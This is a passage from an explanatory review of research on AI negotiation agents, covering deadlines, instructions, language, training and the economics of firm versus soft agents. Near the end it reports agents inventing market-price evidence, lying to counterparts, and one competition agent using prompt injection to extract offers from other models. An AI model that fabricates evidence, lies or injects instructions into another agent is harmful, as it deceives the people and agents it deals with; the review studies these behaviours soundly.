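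The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the time remaining. When the limit was a number of turns, from five to nine, they reached a deal in at least 98%. The time limit allowed nearly seven messages on average, so the agents had enough turns to agree but didn't act as though time was running out.

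The countdown made agents more willing to accept offers but didn't make the offers better. For an offer of the same value, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. A repeated reminder to act with urgency raised the deal rate even further, although it didn't say how much time was left. The countdown raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without it.

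GPT-5.1 would therefore look stubborn to a researcher who limited negotiations by time and eager to agree to one who limited them by number of turns. The urgency reminder helped here because a real deadline was close. The same reminder could cause premature agreement in a negotiation without a deadline, but Sehgal and colleagues did not test that.

Liang and Xu's agents normally knew how quickly delay would shrink each side's profits. When Liang and Xu removed this penalty, negotiations lasted 4.02 rounds on average instead of 3.39, but the agents captured about the same share of the possible surplus before discounting.

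The researchers also told agents a false cost of delay. When waiting actually cost 10% per round, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if their instructions exaggerated the cost. No model did better as a seller this way. A more hurried agent is therefore not always worse for its principal. However, the gains might be smaller in a new test, because the researchers chose the best of three settings after seeing the results.

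### Free conversation or formal offers

Liang and Xu reran their main experiment with agents exchanging only numbers, which should make them bargain harder if friendly conversation had made them soft. Five of the nine models divided the surplus about as before. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against a copy of itself rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while for Google's two stronger models the surplus shifted towards the seller. Overall, agents closed slightly fewer deals (96.4%, down from 98.9%).

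In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues removed only the counterpart's messages. The models kept the same ranking and usually did at least as well without the messages. Conversation may hurt an agent's results, but removing it does not reliably make the agent firmer.

The Oxford study by Albayaydh and Zhao tested a stricter format. Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. In the basic version, one agent valued each unit of the first good at 2 points and each unit of the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred was worth 400 points in total, while splitting both goods evenly was worth 300, or 75% of the maximum.

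In one condition the agents simply talked. In a second they had to use formal offers and acceptances, and in a third the software also checked each message against the rules. Each condition had 30 trials with Llama 3.1 8B and 30 with Llama 4 Scout.

Llama 3.1 reached agreement in about 97% of free conversations and 100% of structured ones, a difference of one trial in 30. An early run had shown a gap of 30 percentage points, with agreement in only 70% of free conversations, but the program used to detect agreements had missed some. In a new run, a better program detected agreement in 90% of free conversations. The researchers then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements, which brought the rate to about 97%. In one of them, the agents had settled on 60 units of one good and 40 of the other but had never written the word "ACCEPT".

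Formal offers may have improved the deals themselves, but the improvement is clear for only one model. Among successful trials, Llama 4 Scout's share of the maximum joint value rose from 76% in free conversation to 84% with formal offers, while Llama 3.1's barely changed, from 75% to 76%. Both models' results in free conversation are close to what an even split would give.

The unstructured instructions asked the agents to find a division acceptable to both, and did not prompt them to look for trades. An agent that proposed an even split was following these instructions. Joint value also can't show whether one agent conceded too much, so this experiment provides little evidence about softness towards a counterpart.

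### The same bargain in English and Korean

In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate with itself in English and Korean over 12 items from Craigslist. The buyer's instructions made it cooperative, headstrong or neither, and the seller either urgently needed cash or did not. The agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

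The gap depended on the buyer's instructions:

| Buyer's instructions | Deals in English | Deals in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Sellers conceded much more in Korean than in English. Buyers opened at about the same prices in both languages and conceded slightly less in Korean, so softer buyers do not explain the extra Korean deals. Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, but most of the averages cover different sets of deals because so many English negotiations failed.

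This problem doesn't affect the cooperative buyers, because they closed almost every deal in both languages. When the seller had no urgent need for cash, the price averaged 94% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's in English and 70% in Korean. If the targets were $40 apart, the buyer would have paid about $9 more in English than in Korean.

The instructions changed language along with the conversation, so the Korean instructions may have come across as stronger or weaker than the English ones. The buyer and seller also always shared a language, so it is impossible to tell which side caused the change. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the test with Qwen3.7 Flash, the deal rate rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but with only 12 items, the true difference could be close to zero.

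### What each side knows

Giving an agent more information can make it softer or firmer. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the better-informed side did worse with all five models. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 sellers scored 0.41 below their buyers on a normalised scale. When only the buyer was informed, the sellers scored 0.29 above their buyers, and when neither was informed, the two sides scored nearly the same. Depending on which of these setups they used, a researcher could have concluded that the model was soft as a seller, soft as a buyer or neither.

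*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Copies of each model bargained over a single item. In one version they learned only whether a profitable price existed, and in another they learned the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. The score was 1 for an even split, less for an uneven one and 0 for no deal.

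With up to six messages, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A pair would score 0.17 if every deal gave one side about 96% of the surplus, though failed negotiations can also lower the score.

Exact information could also make agents too firm. In an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price, Claude Opus 5.5 agents given exact information demanded more, and many worthwhile trades failed. The group's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum.

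### How instructions can manufacture softness

Leaving out the principal's outside option can turn a sensible acceptance into a premature one. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and has an offer of $88. If the buyer's agent holds out, there is a 70% chance that the seller drops to $84 and a 30% chance that the seller leaves.

An agent that knows of no alternative compares a certain gain of $12 with a 70% chance of $16, which is worth $11.20, so it should accept. But if the principal can buy the same item elsewhere for $90, failing to reach a deal still leaves a gain of $10. Holding out is then worth 0.7 × $16 + 0.3 × $10 = $14.20, so the agent should refuse. An agent that accepts because nobody told it about the $90 alternative is not soft, although its decision lowers the principal's expected gain.

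Two studies, one by Liang and Xu and the other by Zhang and colleagues, set the value of walking away to zero, so their tests can't show how well an agent would use a good alternative. Mentioning an alternative may not be enough to change how an agent bargains. In the house sales studied by Shah and colleagues, the strength of the seller's alternatives made no difference to GPT-4.1-mini's median price.

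Scoring only agreement creates a stronger bias. If a deal counts as 1 and no deal as 0, accepting $88 at once scores 1 and holding out scores 0.7 on average. The price no longer matters, so the best strategy is to accept anything the rules allow. Even if the agent never sees the score, ranking agents by deal rate will put the most accommodating ones near the top.

Instructions about how to behave can also have large effects. Eom and Khandwekar told their cooperative buyers to value a quick deal and concede readily, which is close to telling them to bargain softly. In *Deal Me Maybe*, buyers told to act angry closed 0.4% of deals, while those told to act happy closed 28.9%. Changing the seller's emotion had a smaller effect on the deal rate, partly because the buyer made the final decision.

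Unclear limits can instead make negotiators stubborn. Eom and Khandwekar gave each side a target price but no limit. A person who hopes to pay $60 might agree to $75, but many of the neutral English-speaking buyers treated the target as the most they could pay. When the seller had no urgent need for cash, 32 of these 36 negotiations failed, and in 28 of them the buyer walked away. Adding one sentence with the buyer's real limit might have prevented many of these failures.

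### When the model matters more

Evidence from Anthropic's markets, however, suggests that instructions are not the only cause of soft bargaining. In Project Swap, changing the model affected agents' results more than changing their instructions did, and in Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no clear effect on prices.

The models Zhang and colleagues tested also kept their bargaining styles when the role, the opener or the counterpart's behaviour changed. On four measures of style, each model's variation across types of counterpart was only 12% to 43% as large as the variation between models. Every model had the same basic instructions throughout, so these results show that models bargain differently in the same setup, but not how far new instructions could change them.

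Liang and Xu's results seem to point to the setup as the cause. The stated costs of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that their design could explain. The model's capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. But the costs ranged from 10% to 60% of profits per round, and rational bargainers would also have divided the surplus very differently across that range. The calculation also left out which company made the model, although buyers' shares differed widely between companies.

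Whether the choice of model matters more than the wording of the instructions depends on how much the models and the instructions differ. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did almost equally well against Zhang and colleagues' simulator, so even a modest change of wording could matter more than the choice between them. GPT-4o-mini did so much worse that most changes of wording probably wouldn't close the gap.

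### An experiment to separate the two

A factorial experiment tests combinations of changes instead of changing one thing at a time. Suppose two models get these shares of the surplus under two sets of instructions:

| | "Get the best price" | "Find an acceptable deal" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 48% |

The models are almost equal on average, at 50% and 49%. The second wording lowers the average by 11 percentage points, but A drops by 20 points and B by only 2. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that B is the softer model, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite.

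A full test could use six models and two versions of each of nine features: role, opener, cost of delay, free text or formal offers, stated goal, whether the instructions mention the outside option, language, size of the stakes, and whether the agent thinks it faces a human or an AI. That makes 512 setups, but a carefully chosen quarter of them would be enough to measure the effect of each feature and each pair of features. Running 30 negotiations for each model in each of those 128 setups would take 23,040 negotiations, about one and a half times as many as the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues.

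The counterpart should be a simulator like Zhang and colleagues', with rules for making and accepting offers that don't change with the language or the "human" label. The principal's true outside option should also stay the same whether or not the instructions mention it, and the score should include its value when the agent walks away. Each instruction should have several wordings. Varying the language of the instructions separately from the language of the conversation would remove the main ambiguity in the Korean results.

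If the models ranked in roughly the same order of softness in every setup, softness would be mostly a trait of the model. If nearly all of them conceded under a particular set of instructions, the instructions would be the better explanation. Testing OLMo-3-7B from before and after preference training would also show in which setups, if any, that training makes a model softer.

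## Can agents learn to hold out, and how hard should they bargain?

A principal who wants a firmer agent can retrain the model, change its instructions or add software that helps it plan. Training has produced the clearest changes so far, though it can also teach bad habits. Changing the instructions has had mixed results, and planning software mostly helps weaker models.

### Teaching a small model to open low

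For Microsoft's SocialRL project, Hua and colleagues started with an open Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy for each of six tasks: two that divide items, two that haggle over a price, one that negotiates a job offer and one that schedules a meeting. The reward depended only on the outcome. For a buyer in the price tasks, it was

reward = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

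The reward stays between 0 and 1, and failing to agree earns 0. In the task built from Craigslist listings, the highest price is the listing price and the lowest is the buyer's private target. If the seller lists an item at $275 and the buyer hopes to pay $209, a deal at $242 earns 0.5.

On this task, the model trained first by imitating example negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows the buyer's average offers at each stage, converted to dollars for the $275 item.

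| Stage | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Openings below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

Most of the change in opening offers came from imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered them a little more and slowed the concessions that followed. It could not have taught low openings by itself, because it strengthens moves the model already tries, and the untrained model almost never opened below its target. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning did not improve the model's Craigslist results.

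In one negotiation over the $275 item, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full listing price. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and paid $190. On average, training raised the Craigslist reward from 0.32 to 0.58.

The gain was larger in Marketplace, the other price task, where the average reward rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The untrained buyer's opening offer averaged 96% of its limit, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that limit or mentioned a budget. After training, the buyer opened at 36% of its limit and almost never revealed it.

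In the Yale experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning undid the firmness the models had learned from examples. The rewards may explain the difference, since SocialRL's depended only on the outcome, while Yale's also gave points for readable and consistent moves. Imitation doesn't always make a model firmer. In a SocialRL task where two campers divide food, water and firewood, imitation raised the share of games in which the agent conceded too much from 17% to 29%, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 14%.

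In the scheduling task, training agents to hold out got them better times but also led to more missed meetings. A copy trained only on Marketplace arranged a meeting in 92% of games, but it got its principal's favourite available time in only 16% and scored zero in 63%. Training on scheduling cut the share of games that ended in a meeting to 74%, raised the share with the favourite time to 38% and lowered the share of zeros to 35%. A zero means either no meeting or the worst available time, so the worst time fell from about 55% of games to 9%, while missed meetings rose from 8% to 26%. The reward treats these two outcomes as equally bad, but a principal who would take a bad time over no meeting might have been better served by the copy trained only on Marketplace.

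An agent that learns to hold out in one task may not do so in another. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace reward from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist reward from 0.32 to 0.17. Across the six tasks, the specialised copies averaged 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 without this training, so a principal may gain as much by switching to a newer general model.

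### Does training help larger models more?

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* studies four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, trained by reinforcement learning as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller's score ranged from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal. The models trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

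The table compares two learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. Each version played 1,152 test negotiations.

| Parameters (billions) | Gain at the basic rate | Gain at triple the rate | Final score at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.518 |
| 12 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.601 |
| 31 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.623 |

At the basic learning rate, small models seem unable to learn much. At triple that rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained more than any other, so a small model's poor result may come from its training settings rather than its size. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, so the results don't establish a general trend.

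Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504 as sellers in the same test, and the trained 4.5-billion-parameter model matched them. But the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.525 before training, which suggests that the two leading models had a lot of room to improve in this game.

The larger models learned to start with specific demands. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter seller named contract terms in its first message in 2% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, it did so in 77%. Those terms would have been worth 0.74 to the seller if the buyer had accepted them immediately, and the final deals were worth 0.13 less. This fits the evidence that opening offers influence the result. However, the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most, and it named terms in its first message in only 21% of negotiations, so it must have gained mainly by other means.

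These sellers learned to get better terms, but they had no reason to learn when to walk away, because their reward was lower for failing to agree than for signing the worst possible contract. A principal with a good outside option would need an agent whose training reward accounts for that option.

Training can also go too far. At ten times the basic rate, the smallest model gained 0.050 on average, but most of the gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is related to the models it had practised with. In its failed negotiations, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything, though more than half of its messages began with "I appreciate".

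### Better instructions and planning software

Changing an agent's instructions is easier than retraining it, but sensible instructions can fail. In the Salesforce car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues tried a template that paired every concession with a demand. The template did not make contracts more efficient, and agents that knew each other's priorities closed fewer deals with it. If failed negotiations count as zero, these agents' average scores fell from about 0.63 to 0.56 for buyers and from 0.38 to 0.37 for sellers.

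With 100 negotiations in each condition, the drop in the deal rate could be due to chance. Among agents that did not know each other's priorities, 5% of negotiations failed both with and without the template.

SocialRL reports a similar result for a prompt that told the untrained model to work out what the counterpart wanted, choose a move and predict the response. The model's average score over four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model on examples in which GPT-5.2 went through the same three steps raised the score to 0.546, while training on the moves alone raised it only to 0.500.

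The trained versions that better predicted the counterpart's next move tended to score higher. Skill at identifying the counterpart's preferences made little difference. This might help explain the Salesforce result, because an agent that knows the buyer wants a sedan can still fail to predict how the buyer will respond when the agent asks for more money in return.

Instructions can work well in other settings. In the MIT competition, the agent that earned the most points in negotiations with several issues had instructions to prepare before making an offer. It had to set its goals and walk-away point, consider the counterpart's priorities and compare strategies, all without revealing this reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues report that its counterparts were the second most satisfied in the competition. The instructions combined many kinds of advice, so we can't tell which kinds helped.

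PieArena tests a more elaborate aid, called a harness. One part of the software tracks the negotiation and what the other side seems to want, and another sets goals and tactics for each round. Zhu and colleagues had copies of each model negotiate a job offer with and without the harness, and had 23 pairs of business students negotiate the same offer. The table shows the surplus as a share of the maximum.

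| Negotiators | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |
| Business students | 87% | – |

The harness helped the weaker negotiators most, since GPT-5 had little room to improve. But in negotiations with several issues, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations that were correct fell from 80% to 57% with the harness, perhaps because the extra notes gave the model too much to keep track of.

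The researchers also had GPT-5 negotiate with students who had just taken a negotiation course, to test whether it could claim a good share of the surplus as well as create a large one. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 was the buyer and took 60% of the surplus on average. It took the larger share both with and without the harness. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, GPT-5 used the harness and took 46% to the students' 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

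GPT-5 was therefore not soft on price, even against people with training. The job negotiation differed in ways that may have helped the students. It covered several issues, they did it as a take-home assignment, and they had just been coached on this kind of bargaining.

### If every principal sends a firm agent

When one principal gets a firmer agent, the other can do the same. Suppose two soft agents always agree and divide a $40 surplus equally. When a firm agent meets a soft one, the firm agent gets $30 and the soft one gets $10. Two firm agents also divide the surplus equally, but they reach a deal only with probability *q*. Each cell shows your gain, followed by the other principal's.

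| | Other agent is soft | Other agent is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Your agent is soft** | $20, $20 | $10, $30 |
| **Your agent is firm** | $30, $10 | $20*q*, $20*q* |

If the other principal sends a soft agent, you gain $30 with a firm agent and $20 with a soft one. If the other principal sends a firm agent, you gain $20*q* with a firm agent and $10 with a soft one. So when *q* is above one half, a firm agent is better whatever the other principal does. The other principal faces the same choice, so both send firm agents and each gains $20*q*. Unless firm agents always agree, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have gained more, $20, if both had sent soft agents.

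When *q* is below one half, a principal who expects to face a firm agent does better by sending a soft one. If *q* is 25%, for example, a soft agent earns $10 against a firm one, while two firm agents would earn only $5 each. Each principal would therefore like to commit to a firm agent first, so that the other does better by sending a soft one.

Current agents probably have a *q* well above one half. In the PieArena contests between different models, deal rates ranged from 79% to 96%, and in TERMS-Bench, leading models closed at least 95% of feasible deals with the simulated counterpart. Two especially firm agents might agree less often than these rates suggest. But if *q* were 95%, the temptation to choose a firm agent would be strong, and each principal would lose only $1 when both did.

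The table's figures also hold only if a firm agent always reaches a deal with a soft one. If the two reached a deal only 60% of the time, the firm agent would earn $18 on average, less than a soft agent would earn in its place. The firm agent has to reach a deal in more than two-thirds of these negotiations to be the better choice. But an agent can still do well when its offers are often refused. In the chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues found that the Bayesian program earned the most even though other players often refused its aggressive offers.

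Real principals choose among many models. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, analyse this choice as a "meta-game" in which the strategies are the models. They had models divide items that the two sides valued differently, estimated the game's payoffs from the results and looked for equilibria, in which no principal would gain by being the only one to switch models.

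This kind of analysis can give a different answer from a ranking by average score. Suppose again that *q* is 25%. In a tournament with mostly soft opponents, a firm agent would earn nearly $30 per negotiation and finish first. If every principal then chose the firm agent because of its ranking, it would earn $5 per negotiation.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) argue that mediators should help principals choose their agents as well as help the agents negotiate. In our example, a marketplace could offer to choose an agent for anyone who signed up. If both principals signed up, it would give both soft agents, and if only one did, it would give that one a firm agent. A principal who refused to sign up would then face a firm agent and gain at most the larger of $10 and $20*q*. Unless firm agents always agree, both would do better to sign up and gain $20 each. The scheme works only if the marketplace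 can prevent either principal from secretly making its agent firmer.

### Warm words and firm terms

In the MIT competition, warm agents closed more deals than cold ones but earned less from each. According to Walsh, aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to end up with no deal.

These results don't show that a friendly tone caused the lower earnings per deal. The entrants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have asked for flexibility on price. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give agents the same limits and schedule of concessions, then change only the wording of their messages.

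SocialRL shows that a model can become more polite and firmer at the same time, so a principal doesn't have to accept worse terms to get a polite agent. As the agent in the camping task learned to protect its most valuable supplies, the share of its messages that were polite rose from 16% to 59%, and the share with phrases such as "final offer" rose from 1% to 11%.

Courtesy may also matter when the counterpart is a person. In the MIT competition, warmer agents left their counterparts more satisfied. The satisfaction ratings came from other agents, but they correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from people.

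### How hard to press a weaker counterpart

A counterpart may be weak because it has a poor outside option or because its agent bargains badly. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* examines the second kind of weakness in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, including games about dividing items and negotiating treaties. In these games, more capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker agents. A weaker side might still come out ahead if the total grew enough, but its agent would get it a smaller share.

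An agent has good reason to press hard anyway. The money belongs to the principal, who may have chosen an agent to get the best price. A counterpart can refuse any offer worse than its outside option. The agent also can't easily tell which counterparts are weak, because their limits are private. If it lowered its demands whenever a seller claimed to be desperate, every seller would have a reason to make that claim.

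The right to refuse protects people less when their own agent bargains badly. As in Project Deal, the agent can accept a poor price within its principal's limit, and the principal may never notice. If better agents cost more, those who can afford them will gain at the expense of those who can't, even when both sides have equally good alternatives.

Competition may not restrain an agent when the counterpart has no good alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because the weaker side may stay even if the other treats it badly. In our table, a firm agent would then almost always get its deal, so its principal would lose little by pressing as hard as possible. This could matter for small suppliers that depend on one large customer and have little power to object. Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, already use AI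 agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

The dispute is easier to settle when it is about the agent's methods. After imitation training, SocialRL's Craigslist buyer cited market prices or comparable items in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. It had no data on comparable prices, so it invented some of these references. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation of their training. A principal who wants a low price may still not want an agent that makes up evidence to get it.

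One of the agents that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will follow them. It got counterparts to reveal offers they might make, then pushed back whenever they proposed anything less generous. Counterparts' ratings of how the negotiation had gone placed it in the bottom 12% of agents. The competition also counted those ratings, so the tactic hurt the agent's overall result, though in a single sale without ratings nothing would have offset the gain.

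Lying seems to help agents a little. In PieArena, language models acting as judges estimated how often each agent lied. An agent that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, or 76 cents of our $40 surplus. The analysis can't show that the lies caused the gain, and some agents did well with few lies. Grok 4 bargained competitively with a lie rate of 11%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

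A rule against deception would therefore probably cost principals much less than a rule that made agents offer generous prices. It would also be easier to enforce. An auditor can compare an agent's claim about market prices with the information the agent had, but can't tell whether a price of $72 was too harsh without knowing both sides' limits and alternatives.

Honest agents would still differ in skill, and the better one would usually get more. To prevent this, a marketplace could offer both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in the version of Project Deal where people exchanged real goods. Neither side could then gain by paying for a better model, although the side with better alternatives to the deal would still have an advantage.
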